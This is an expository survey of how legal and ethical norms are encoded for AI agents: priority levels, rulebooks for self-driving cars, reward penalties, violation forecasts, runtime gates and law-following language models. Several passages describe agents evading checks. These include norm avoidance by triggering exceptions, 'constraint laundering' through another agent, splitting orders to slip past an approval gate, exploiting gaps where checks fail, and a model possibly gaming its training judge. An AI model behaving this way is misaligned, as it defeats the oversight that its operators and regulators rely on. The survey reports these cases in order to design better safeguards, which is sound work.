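The level `l` orders constraints by priority. The program first minimises the total weight of violations at the highest level, then uses each lower level only to choose among combinations that tie on the levels above. In a dilemma that goes back to Plato, someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. Hatschka and colleagues put the promise on level 2 and the child's emergency on level 3, so the emergency would take priority over any number of such promises.

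Weights within a level are added together. Suppose an agent can fulfil either one large duty or three small ones that together matter just as much. Hatschka and colleagues would put all four duties on the same level, with a weight of 3 for the large duty and 1 for each small one. Fulfilling the large duty then ranks equal to fulfilling all three small ones and above fulfilling any two.

They also give a procedure for assigning levels. The encoder lists which obligations outrank which others. Obligations that outrank nothing go on level 2, since level 1 is reserved for the shared rules. The encoder then removes these obligations from the list, puts the ones that now outrank nothing on level 3, and repeats until none are left.

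This procedure can create rankings that nobody chose. Suppose an encoder has decided that protecting pedestrians outranks the speed limit and that the speed limit outranks parking rules, but hasn't compared any of them with a ban on noise at night. The procedure puts parking and noise on level 2, the speed limit on level 3 and pedestrians on level 4. The program will then make any amount of noise at night to avoid speeding. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes all obligations comparable and that some sets of norms may need solutions that can't be compared with each other.

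### What the agent believes and what is true

Whether a norm applies often depends on facts that an agent can't see. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's main example, an emergency vehicle is coming up behind a self-driving car. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right for emergency vehicles. Another, with weight 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but can't tell whether there is a cyclist.

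Engesser and Ciabattoni count violations in two ways. The *objective* count uses the actual facts. The *subjective* count uses the agent's beliefs and the worst case for anything they leave open.

| Decision | Objective, no cyclist | Objective, cyclist present | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay in place | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the subjective count, the car stays where it is. If there is actually no cyclist, it has blocked the emergency vehicle unnecessarily.

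Assuming the worst ignores probabilities. If the car averaged over the possibilities and the chance of a cyclist were $p$, the expected penalty for moving right would be $2p$, and the car would move whenever $p$ was below one half. That seems far too bold with a cyclist's life at stake, which suggests that the weight of 2 is too low. But under the worst-case method, the car would not move right even if the chance were one in a million. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging because the possibilities an agent can't rule out may not be equally likely.

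They prove that the two counts agree under certain conditions, mainly that every norm's condition refers to the agent's own beliefs and that those beliefs are true. In the example, the norms would become "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and you can rule out a cyclist" and "don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist". The car would then break no norm on either count by staying put.

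This rewording changes the law, though. A car with a dirty camera that blocks an ambulance on an empty road violates the original norms but fully complies with the reworded ones, so its owner has less reason to clean the camera. The assumption that beliefs are true also fails in practice. If violations are judged by the car's beliefs, the Waymo car whose remote assistant wrongly answered "No" broke no norm by driving past the school bus.

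When each norm depends only on the agent's beliefs, a computer can quickly translate the decision into *weighted partial MaxSAT*, a well-studied type of problem with hard clauses and weighted soft clauses. A solver looks for an assignment of true and false to the variables that makes every hard clause true and minimises the total weight of the false soft clauses. For each norm, the translation adds a variable that is true exactly when the agent violates the norm, and a soft clause stating that the variable is false. The weight of that clause is the norm's strictness weight.

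In the reworded example, the solver only has to decide whether the car moves right. Since the car can't rule out a cyclist, it can't violate the duty to move, and it violates the prohibition if and only if it moves. The solver therefore keeps the car in place. The translation is fast, but solving the resulting problem can take very long in the worst case. Engesser and Ciabattoni haven't implemented the translation yet, so they haven't measured how it performs with hundreds of norms.

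### Time first or penalties first

Tummala and Inclezan's working system plans trips for a simulated car. Its traffic code separates strict norms from *defeasible* ones, which contain the word "normally" and can have exceptions. A strict norm overrides any defeasible norm that conflicts with it. This distinction comes from defeasible logic, which *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) applies to legal texts. Strict norms have no exceptions, but the car can still violate them, and it receives penalty points for violating either kind.

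Encoders can also rank defeasible norms against each other. In the traffic code, the norms against speeding override the permissions to proceed on a green or yellow light, so a green light doesn't allow the car to cross at 85 mph. Without that preference, the program would find two acceptable readings of the code, one permitting the fast crossing and one forbidding it. Tummala and Inclezan treat such ambiguity as a defect in the code and assume the encoder has removed it.

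Rolling through a stop sign adds 2 penalty points, and running a red light adds 3. On one test trip, breaking rules cut the time from 67 units to 30. The ordinary plan for that trip takes the car on a longer route and has it wait for a stopped school bus. The emergency plan takes it past a "Do not enter" sign at 45 mph in a 15 mph zone and later along a 25 mph street at 85 mph.

On that last street, the car would have scored the same at 65 mph as at 85, because any speed above 55 mph takes 5 units of time and any speed 20 mph or more over the limit carries a 3-point penalty. Coarse bands like these make the scale easy to set, but they add no penalty when a serious violation gets worse.

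The emergency mode puts time first, so even a million penalty points can't outweigh one unit of time. Without the separate ban on plans that endanger people, the 50-point penalty for endangering them wouldn't stop an agent from choosing such a plan if it were faster.

On one test trip, Tummala and Inclezan's system stopped for pedestrians crossing the car's route, even in an emergency. An earlier system by Harders and Inclezan, which looked only for the plan with the fewest steps, drove on without stopping. For cases in which every option endangers someone, Tummala and Inclezan would replace the ban with a soft constraint on a third level, above both time and ordinary penalties, so that the car would minimize harm before considering anything else.

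The calculations are slow for a map with only 14 locations. The first version took between 3.6 and 5.5 seconds per trip with six possible speeds, and between 12.6 and 18.6 seconds with eleven. The earlier system needed less than 2 seconds, but it did little to choose sensible speeds and sometimes drove at 5 mph on a 25 mph road. Tummala and Inclezan then stopped their program from checking norms about actions that were physically impossible at the time, such as stopping at a place where the car wasn't. That cut the times to about 3 seconds with six speeds and between 4.5 and 6 seconds with eleven. A car at 30 mph covers over 100 feet in 3 seconds, so the program was fast enough to plan a route but too slow to decide what to do when a child runs into the road.

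### When a large weight can replace a ranking

A designer can sometimes get the effect of levels from weights alone. As with the brake inspection and the mileage forms, the higher norm's weight has to exceed the largest total that the lower violations could reach. Suppose there are three levels with ten yes-or-no norms each. If the lowest norms have weight 1, their total can't exceed 10, so a weight of 11 is enough for the middle level. The two lower levels together can then reach 10 + 110 = 120, so the top norms need a weight of 121. In general, with $n$ yes-or-no norms per level, a norm on level $k$ needs a weight of

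$$(n+1)^{k-1}$$

These weights grow quickly. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules behind nuTonomy's self-driving cars. The cars used about 15 rules, but the developers estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. With 17 yes-or-no rules in each of 12 groups, the top weight would be $18^{11}$, or about 64 trillion. Machine-learning software often stores numbers to about seven significant digits, so adding a violation of weight 1 to a penalty that large would not change the stored total.

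No finite weight can guarantee that a higher-ranked norm always wins if violations of lower-ranked norms have no maximum, or if violations of the higher-ranked norm can be arbitrarily small. Suppose a van must keep a legal distance from a school bus, this norm ranks above punctuality, and the van can be at most 60 minutes late. If the penalties are 1 point per minute late and 61 points per foot too close, stopping a full foot too close is worse than any possible delay. But stopping one inch too close adds only about 5 points, so the van will do it to save 6 minutes. With a higher weight, the van would still stop too close, but by a smaller distance.

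When both quantities vary continuously, no formula that gives each outcome a single score can reproduce the ranking. Each possible shortfall would need its own interval of scores to cover every possible delay, and the number line can't fit that many separate intervals. Programs with levels avoid the problem by comparing outcomes one level at a time.

### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues avoid unwanted rankings with the *rulebook*, a set of constraint functions whose ranking may be incomplete. One rule can rank above another, the two can be equal, or they may not have been compared. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as a pair that can't be compared. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) calls one outcome "at least as desirable as" another if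 every rule on which it does worse is offset by an improvement in a higher-priority rule.

For example, suppose an obstacle blocks a car's lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane with too little clearance, or cross the lane boundary and pass at a safe distance. If getting past the obstacle ranks highest, and nobody has ranked clearance against lane keeping, the rulebook rules out stopping but allows either way of passing. In a test by Censi and colleagues, the car crossed the boundary when they ranked clearance higher and squeezed past within the lane when they ranked lane keeping higher.

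A car must still choose an action when the rulebook doesn't rank two conflicting rules, so nuTonomy's developers added rankings until the order was complete. Starting with an incomplete rulebook has the advantage of making clear who chose each ranking. Censi and colleagues want national regulation, based on public debate, to set the important rankings, especially those about safety and liability, and manufacturers to set the rest.

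A manufacturer can make three kinds of change to a rulebook that provably never reverse a preference it already contains: ranking two rules that nobody has compared, merging rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and adding a new rule below all the others. Weights are therefore allowed only between rules of equal rank. The restriction on new rules fits awkwardly with *lex posterior*, the principle that a new statute prevails over older ones that conflict with it, because a new rule is sure to preserve existing preferences only at the bottom of the rulebook. A legislature that passes an important new traffic law therefore has to reopen the ranking.

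One of their experiments shows how much the ranking can matter. The software registered two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead and moving slowly towards the car, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. A collision was unavoidable. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The developers then ranked collisions that would be the car's fault above those caused by others. This time the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The collision happened at a higher speed, but it was not the car's fault. A legislature might approve of that trade-off, but a manufacturer with an interest in avoiding liability should not be the one to make it.

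Rankings may also have to change with the situation. *ScenicRules* gives emergency vehicles as an example and lets users reorder whole groups of rules. It can also learn an order by swapping groups until the rulebook matches people's judgments of recorded drives as closely as possible.

A rule's rank has no effect if the function that checks the rule can never register a violation. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) evaluates a driving controller against 25 ranked rules. The entries for turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no car can violate, and two others measure how closely the car follows a recorded drive instead of any legal or safety requirement. The paper labels these entries, but someone who saw only the ranking would think it covered more law than it does.

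### A tiny breach at the top

Under a strict ranking, avoiding even the slightest breach of a higher norm takes priority over every norm below it. For example, if the minimum gap to cyclists ranks above every delivery duty, a van carrying urgent medicine will crawl behind a cyclist for twenty minutes rather than pass one inch too close.

Small risks have the same effect. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car driving at 15 metres per second comes within 25 metres of pedestrians on the pavement. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians ranks first and staying in lane second, with traffic flow and passenger comfort below both. Slowing down makes some pedestrians think the car is giving way, so they step into the road.

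| Option | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Impact speed squared | Lower-ranked violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Brake gently | 1% | 175 | Slows traffic a little |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | Slows traffic a lot and jolts passengers |
| Move 1 metre out of lane | 0 | 0 | Leaves the lane |

If any risk of a collision counts, the car must stop or leave its lane whenever it approaches a group of people on the pavement. Lane keeping ranks above traffic flow and comfort, so the car would brake hard each time.

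Wongpiromsarn's remedy is to give each rule a tolerance and count only the risk above it:

$$v = \max(0,\ \text{risk} - \text{tolerance})$$

If the car is allowed a 0.1 percent chance of collision, it keeps going. If the allowed chance is lower and the car may leave its lane by up to a metre, it moves over. Moving over looks ideal in the table, but this rulebook has no rule about hitting other cars. Wongpiromsarn mentions a real incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

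The car brakes gently if the designer measures risk by the worst possible impact and sets the tolerance between 175 and 225, even though a collision is then ten times as likely as if it drove on. Each of the four options is therefore best under some choice of measure and tolerance, with the rules ranked the same way each time. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is best for everyone, and cites research in which people disagreed about the best way to drive.

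Tolerances also make the car ignore any risk below them. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent, it would choose a 0.09 percent chance of hitting someone over a 0.01 percent chance for a slightly smoother ride. The designer could add the remaining risk as a separate rule ranked just above comfort, but the tiniest difference in risk would again outweigh any gain in comfort. The designer could avoid both problems by ranking that rule equally with comfort and merging the two, but would then have to choose a weight that sets how much extra comfort justifies a given risk.

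## How is an agent made to satisfy the constraints?

Constraint functions have no effect until designers connect them to the agent. Designers can subtract penalties from the reward during training, or have the agent keep a separate forecast of its violations and consult it before the task score. They can also restrict training to strategies that comply, or leave training unchanged and check each action as the agent takes it. The same function can be used with any of these methods, but it prevents different mistakes in each.

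### Penalties in the training reward

Madan (2025), in *ArGen*, trained a small language model as a medical information assistant. Its answers had to be safe, stay within medicine and be helpful. For each training question the model wrote six answers, and a second language model, Google's Gemini, scored them on each aim. A program then combined the scores into one reward:

$$R = P_{\text{scope}} \sum_i \lambda_i R_i + P_{\text{sev}}$$

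Here $R_i$ is the score on aim $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. The scope factor $P_{\text{scope}}$ is 1 for an answer that stays within medicine, 0 for one that strays badly, and between 0 and 1 for milder lapses. The severity penalty $P_{\text{sev}}$ is −1 for a major violation, −0.5 for a minor one and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm compares the six answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely.

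Suppose a patient asks about a persistent cough and a new phone plan. One answer deals with both at length and scores 0.8 for safety, 0.2 for scope and 0.9 for helpfulness. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the weighted sum is 0.59. The scope factor cancels this, and the severity penalty brings the reward down to −1. Another answer discusses the cough and politely declines the rest. It scores 0.8, 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.82. (Madan describes the weights in two ways, with 40 percent for either safety or scope, but the published totals fit only 40 percent for scope.)

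Madan tested the trained model on 100 difficult questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had taken no part in training, judged the answers. The share of answers with scope violations fell from 34 to 4 percent. The safety score rose from 0.77 to 0.81, while helpfulness fell from 0.60 to 0.55. These figures come from the best of 15 saved versions, though a more typical version had almost the same overall score.

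The explicit penalties contribute little. When Madan switched them off and trained on Gemini's scores alone, the overall score fell by about 1 percent and the scope score barely changed. Training on the penalties without those scores led to a drop of 6 to 9 percent. The penalties may add little because the weighted sum already contains a score for scope. In the cough example, the answer about the phone plan loses by 0.59 to 0.82 even without the scope factor and the severity penalty. A cancelling factor should matter more when an agent can make up for a violation by doing very well on something else.

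Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, objects to multiplying rewards by zero when an agent breaks a rule. If delays have left a van with a score of −30, the multiplication raises its score to 0, so the van gains from the violation. A second violation adds no penalty, since the score is already zero. *ArGen* mostly avoids these problems because its scores aren't negative and it applies the severity penalty after the multiplication.

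Another drawback of putting norms in the reward is that the agent needs more training to learn a new one. Madan proposes keeping the rules running after training so that a compliance team could change them within minutes, but the tested version used them only to calculate rewards.

### A separate forecast of violations

Once a program has added penalties to the task score, the agent can't distinguish a lawful action with a low task score from an unlawful one with a high task score. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld instead gives the agent two separate running estimates for every action in every situation, one of the task score it can expect from then on and one of the violations.

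During training, a program called the normative supervisor writes the norms and the facts of the current situation as a theory in defeasible logic. A theorem prover then checks whether the theory forbids the agent's action. If it does, the agent receives −1, which counts only toward its estimate of violations. With more training, that estimate also reflects violations several steps ahead.

The agent can combine its estimates of expected violations and the task score in a weighted sum, or it can rank them, with violations first and the task score second. The size of the penalty matters in a weighted sum, but in a ranking a penalty of 1 works as well as a penalty of 1,000, because multiplying every violation by the same number doesn't change which action has the fewest.

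Neufeld tried both versions on a game of Pac-Man with one ghost on a five-by-three grid. Pac-Man earns 500 points for eating all the food and, after eating a special pellet, can earn another 200 by eating the ghost. The norms require Pac-Man to be "benevolent", define eating a person as not benevolent, and define a blue ghost as a person. The theorem prover has to derive the ban on eating the blue ghost from these norms.

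After 9,000 training games, the agents played 1,000 test games. In some of them the supervisor also blocked forbidden moves:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score only | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| With violation estimate | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task score only, supervisor blocks moves | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| With violation estimate, supervisor blocks moves | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

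The weighted and ranked versions learned the same strategy, so they share a row. The estimate alone prevented about five sixths of the violations. Blocking prevented all of them but ruined the play of an agent that had never learned to expect it. Neufeld compares this to a car that could have taken another route from the start, but learns only at the boundary of private land that it may not enter, and has to turn back. The best results came from an agent that had learned to avoid violations and also had a supervisor to stop the remaining ones.

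A larger maze with two ghosts had too many situations for the agent to store an estimate for each, so it relied on a few general features. The ranked agent stayed at its starting point in this maze, where it couldn't violate anything. The weighted agent kept playing and won 92 percent of its games. It ate about one ghost every 30 games, while an agent with no norms ate more than three every two games.

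Neufeld then permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The supervisor applied the permission correctly, but the weighted agent kept avoiding both kinds because its features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. An agent can't learn a norm that depends on a difference its features don't record. After Neufeld added colour to the features, the agent ate blue ghosts freely, though it still ate 20 orange ones in 1,000 games.

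The supervisor also handles contrary-to-duty norms badly. Once an agent breaks the main duty, it gets the same penalty whether or not it carries out the fallback duty. For example, the penalty would give a van that has scraped a parked car no incentive to leave a note.

### Exceptions and how agents exploit them

Alcaraz builds on Neufeld's agent with a system called π-NoCCHIO. It keeps the two estimates but replaces the supervisor with several programs representing interested parties, such as a taxi company and the police. Each program supplies arguments about whether a norm applies. For example, traffic law forbids stopping on the road. The company's program supplies the counterargument that the vehicle is a taxi picking up a customer, and the police program counters that with the fact that there is a parking space nearby. Nothing defeats the police program's argument, so the ban applies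 and stopping on the road counts as a violation.

The agent needs these programs only while it learns, so the taxi company can leave its arguments out of the finished car. After an accident, investigators can reconnect them to see which norms applied.

Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi in a ten-by-ten grid. After two million training steps, the taxi delivered its passenger without a violation and earned 77 of the 79 points it could have earned lawfully. It lost the other two because it couldn't see when the time of day was about to change.

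In a second version, the taxi lost no points for time that passed before it picked up the passenger. It earned the maximum of 140.5, again without a violation, by putting off the job until evening, when an exception allowed a taxi with a passenger to exceed the speed limit.

Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to adopting a dog during a Covid lockdown to be allowed outside. A higher strictness weight wouldn't help, because the exception applied and the violation was therefore 0. The proposed remedy is to make the agent track the exceptions it is responsible for. An agent is responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. Avoiding these exceptions then ranks just below avoiding violations and above the task score.

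This needs a limit, since some people adopt a dog simply because they want one. Alcaraz therefore accepts an exception that the agent triggers while pursuing another legitimate goal, if it had no other compliant way to reach that goal. The designer has to specify which goals are legitimate, and if they leave one out, the agent will avoid exceptions it was entitled to use.

Strict ranking causes another problem, because learned estimates are never exact. An agent may reject an excellent action over a difference of 0.001 expected violations that is only an estimation error. Alcaraz instead keeps every action whose expected violations are within a set margin of the lowest. Suppose three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations and earn 10, 15 and 20 points. A strict agent must take the first and earn 10, while an agent with a margin of 0.3 can take the second and earn 15. Like Wongpiromsarn's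 tolerances, the margin permits real violations. With a margin of 1, the simulated taxi took a shortcut across the pavement.

### Searching only among lawful strategies

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* includes the norms in the search for a strategy. As Alcaraz describes it, the agent first learns how likely each action is to lead to each situation. It then lays out the possible futures as a tree and marks the situations that break a norm. It carries the marks back towards the start of the tree along branches with a probability above a threshold, then looks for a strategy that completes the task without entering a marked situation.

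The task score only ranks strategies that have already passed the test for compliance. Doubling the points for every parcel can change which lawful route a delivery van takes, but it can't make the van take an unlawful one. The threshold is the weak point, because the test treats a violation below it as impossible.

The method guarantees only a local optimum, meaning a strategy that small changes can't improve. Suppose a van earns 10 by using the ring road by day. Elm Street is closed to vans by day but open at night, when using it would earn 14. If the van changes one decision at a time, it can try Elm Street by day, which is unlawful, or the ring road at night, which earns only 8. It rejects both, so it never reaches the better strategy of using Elm Street at night.

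Alcaraz doubts the method can scale, because the agent has to store the consequences of every action in every situation. The search also finds nothing when every option breaks a rule, as when the van is at a red light with an ambulance behind it.

### Checks when the agent acts

Checks at the moment of action don't depend on what the agent has learned. SARC, the design by Besanson, has four of them:

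- A gate tests each proposed action before the agent carries it out.
- A monitor watches the action while it runs and can interrupt it, for instance when costs pass a limit.
- An auditor compares the situation before and after. It can't undo the action, but it can slow down or stop the next one.
- A router sends doubtful cases to a person and returns the decision.

Hard constraints belong at the gate, because the auditor could only report the damage after it happened. Soft constraints mostly go to the monitor or the auditor, where there is something to measure. Besanson also defines *escalation constraints*, which hand a decision to a person. These go at the gate if they depend on the proposed action, or to the auditor if they depend on the result.

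For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. For an agent that buys supplies, Besanson encodes this as a rule that holds any order of €50,000 or more until a manager decides. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the system refuses the order. The company picks both numbers with its lawyers, as neither is in Article 14.

The ten-minute limit also has to suit the number of staff. If two managers each take six minutes per order and eight orders arrive per hour, the queueing formula that Besanson uses gives an average wait of about a minute. At 16 orders per hour, the average wait is almost 11 minutes, and the system refuses many orders only because no manager got to them in time.

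Many companies already write access rules in files that a general-purpose program evaluates, a practice known as *policy-as-code*. Besanson regards this as a good way to run SARC's tests. But the program doesn't determine which tests to write, when to run them or what to do when an action fails one.

Besanson compared SARC with simpler arrangements in a simulation of 1,000 purchase orders, repeated with 50 random seeds. The buying agent earned its reward by spending as much as possible. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, which was a hard constraint. Spending of €475,000 or more within 24 hours was supposed to slow the agent down, a soft constraint, and new suppliers needed a review by a person. The average results per run were:

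| Arrangement | Large orders without approval | Times over the spending limit | New suppliers without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 |
| Filter on the agent's text | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 |
| Fixed rules before each order | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 |
| Policy-as-code | 0 | 937.1 | 0 |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 |

SARC went over the spending limit 89.5 percent less often than policy-as-code, but the policy-as-code version had no instruction to slow down after reaching the limit. Besanson expects that policy-as-code would have done about as well as SARC with such an instruction. The comparison therefore shows that it helps to specify a response to a violation, which SARC requires designers to do. SARC also sent more cases to people, 160 per run against 134.

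The zeros depend on exact tests, and few things in law are easier to test than an order's price. Besanson advises against using another language model at the gate, because it would be slow and might give a different answer each time. That leaves the gate with few ways to test norms like reasonable care.

A gate blocks a forbidden action whatever its payoff, so the large possible gain in a gamble like Besanson's can't offset its small risk. But the gate must allow or block the gamble before the outcome is known, so it still needs a limit on risk.

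### Noisy tests and wrong tests

Besanson also ran the simulation with imperfect checks. When the test missed 10 percent of the large orders, the agent placed an average of 2.5 without approval. When the test was exact but enforcement failed 5 percent of the time, it placed 1.2, and with both faults it placed 3.7. Auditing afterwards had let through 26.8, so the gate stopped most violations even with both faults.

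Besanson concludes that the remaining violations depend on errors in the checks rather than on how often the agent could break the rule. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it varied the errors but not the number of large orders. Ten percent of 26.8 is 2.7, which is close to the measured 2.5. An agent that tried to place twice as many large orders would presumably get twice as many past the same gate.

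The simulated errors were also random, whereas real gaps often follow a pattern that an agent can exploit. Suppose the agent wants a machine that costs €60,000 and splits the purchase into two orders of €30,000. Both orders pass the gate, and the log shows that every required check took place. If the duty of oversight covers the purchase as a whole, the company has still broken the law. Besanson accepts that clean logs don't establish compliance with the law.

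A test can also become wrong when a court reinterprets the law. Besanson recommends that each test have an owner, an approval record and a change history, and that legal staff and engineers sign it off together. These records make it easier to find out who chose the €50,000 and when, but they don't show whether it was the right reading of Article 14.

An agent may also get around a gate by asking another agent to do what the gate blocks, which Besanson calls "constraint laundering". SARC therefore passes an agent's constraints on to every agent it calls. If the second agent lacks the information to check a constraint, the first must check it before handing over the work.

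### Violations that training doesn't notice

A more general argument against relying on penalties is that they apply only to violations detected during training. If an agent breaks a norm undetected, it keeps whatever it gained and receives no penalty, so training makes that behaviour more likely. As undetected violations become more common, the drop in detected ones overstates how much the agent's behaviour has improved.

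The argument depends on the agent being able to tell when a check will fail. Suppose speeding earns a van 5 points and carries a penalty of 20. If the check misses one violation in ten at random, the average penalty is still 18, so speeding lowers the van's score. But if the check relies on satellite positioning and never works in tunnels, the van can learn to speed in every tunnel, however large the penalty. Random misses do little harm in training if the penalty is large enough, but they do more harm at a gate, where each miss lets a violation through.

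The argument also assumes that the agent doesn't carry its lessons over to places where nobody checks, but it might. A van that learns to keep to the speed limit on open roads may also keep to it in tunnels, because it has learned to drive that way. Madan reports some evidence of carry-over. On 25 prompts written to make the model break its rules, scope violations fell from 44 to 16 percent, which was still four times the rate on the ordinary test questions.

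The scores from Madan's two judges are evidence on the other side. Safety rose by 0.15 on Gemini's scores, which had shaped the training, but by only 0.04 on Claude's. Helpfulness rose on Gemini's scores and fell on Claude's. The model may have learned to write answers that Gemini scores highly, or the two judges may use their scales differently. They agreed almost exactly on scope violations, which fell from about a third of answers to 4 percent. Claude's scores supported the improvement much more where the rule was fairly clear than where it was vague.

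Designers can look for the gaps by holding back some checks from training and using them only for audits. If an audit shows that the van speeds in tunnels, the designers can repair the constraint function and train again. They shouldn't simply add the audit's check to the reward, because the agent would then learn to satisfy that check, and they would need a new one to find out whether the repair had worked.

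Other methods have the same problem as penalties because they rely on the same functions. An agent with a separate violation estimate learns that estimate from them, and a search among lawful strategies uses them to decide what is lawful. A gate that runs the same function misses the same acts. Training the agent with the gate in place removes the reward for blocked actions but leaves the full reward for violations that the gate misses, so the agent has the same incentive to find them.

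The argument is therefore about using the same set of functions both to train an agent and to check it. A gate helps most when it uses information that training lacked. In the tunnel example, a gate that measured speed from wheel rotation would catch the van, but one that used the same satellite signal would let it through.

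## Should an agent follow encoded law or read the law for itself?

Penalties, searches and gates all need somebody to write constraint functions first. The alternative is to leave the law in ordinary language and have the agent find the relevant provisions, interpret them and refuse any task that would break them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) object that many legal scholars writing about law-abiding machines still assume computers can't interpret vague legal language, and so imagine programmers hard-coding a small, fixed set of rules. Language models can already reason about statutes with some reliability and search for newer ones, and O'Keefe and his co-authors expect future agents to consult lawyers in hard cases too.

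### The case for law in words

In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, Nay argues that no designer can state how desirable every action is in every situation. Every reward function therefore omits something people care about, and an agent that maximises it may sacrifice whatever it omits. Legislators and people who sign contracts can't foresee everything either, so they use standards and rely on shared methods of interpretation. Nay wants AI systems to learn those methods from legal texts, along with what the public wants agents not to do. He would reserve lawmaking for humans, partly because law written by machines would no longer be evidence of what people want.

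This is a good argument against treating any list of weighted constraints as a complete account of good behaviour. It is weaker against a function for one norm, such as a speed limit, because nobody expects that function to cover everything else.

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, wants law to be a "coach" for AI systems as well as an "umpire". In his example, a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for what turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500. The best room costs $1,000, and an equally good hotel in the next city is much cheaper. Criminal law forbids the agent to hack the booking system for a discount, and a constraint function could forbid this too. But agency and contract law also covers the rest of the task. It requires the agent to have authority for the booking and to serve the user rather than a developer who earns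 commission. It also provides ways to interpret a vague instruction, such as looking at past dealings and ordinary commercial practice.

O'Keefe and his co-authors are mainly concerned with getting agents to refuse illegal requests. Their agent is otherwise loyal to its user. They call an agent that would break the law for its user an "AI henchman" and worry most about such agents in government, where legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. They want governments to test whether agents obey the law before deploying them in sensitive roles.

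Like Kolt and colleagues, O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to developers' values because accepted public institutions make and interpret the law. They cite the criticism Google received in 2024 when its Gemini image generator, which the company had tuned for diversity, drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* also presents law as an alternative to developers' values, and adds that obedience to users isn't enough because some users are malicious or indifferent to others.

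An accepted procedure matters most for laws on which people's preferences differ. A critic commenting on the earlier post *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure* argued that an AI system that served human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That may be true of the law against murder, but it doesn't help with laws on which preferences differ.

### What the agent still has to be told

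If an agent reads the law for itself, its designers still face the same choices as people who encode the law. Kolt and colleagues list several. Designers must decide which country's law applies, which could depend on where the agent, its servers, its developer or its user is located. They must also choose the areas of law, the method of interpretation and how certain the agent has to be that it is complying.

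An agent that reads the law for itself also needs something much like a strictness weight, even if its designers express it in words. O'Keefe and his co-authors don't want agents to follow every law, and they consider it far more important that agents avoid murder and breaches of the constitution than jaywalking. They also accept that an agent may sometimes risk a violation, because it is often hard to predict how a law applies and because legal systems need some disobedience to develop.

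Unjust laws are a harder case. Kolt and his co-authors think a well-aligned system must refuse to carry out laws that support genocide or slavery. But if agents choose which laws to obey, the law no longer applies equally to everyone. One suggestion is to rank international human rights above domestic law, which would put the interpretation of broad rights at the top of the ordering.

The agent also needs a way to decide what an unclear law requires. If it relies on its own legal reasoning, it may reach conclusions that no court would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which ties its decisions to the people with authority to settle the question. O'Keefe and his co-authors find prediction more appealing but point out that many rules binding the US executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court.

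The prediction must also exclude outcomes that depend on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. An agent might correctly predict that it would escape punishment in one of these ways, but its act would still be illegal. American federal courts already make restricted predictions of this kind when they apply state law and have to estimate how the state's highest court would decide, without considering that one of its judges might be corrupt.

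### How agents behave with law in words

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested whether agents would avoid copyrighted pictures when choosing images for a web page, T-shirts and caps, or an investor presentation. The agents had 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 copyrighted stock photographs, paired to look alike. To find out which were copyrighted, an agent had to open a file of information about each picture. Agents could complete every task with public-domain pictures, and choosing a copyrighted one counted as a violation.

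The researchers tested 11 models, with 240 runs for each combination of task and instruction, and compared them with 176 people who had no legal training from the study. These are the violation rates for the web page:

| Instruction | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Scout | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 38.3% | 40.4% | 49.6% | 35.7% |
| Respect copyright | 10.8% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 0% |
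| Hurry | 40.0% | 42.5% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 19.6% | 25.8% | 64.6% | 46.7% |

Half the pictures were copyrighted, so an agent that picked one at random would violate copyright in half its runs. Llama-4-Scout did no better when given the plain request. A reminder about copyright helped every model, but they still violated it in about 10 to 25 percent of runs. People did much better with the reminder, though each combination of task and instruction seems to have had only about 15 participants.

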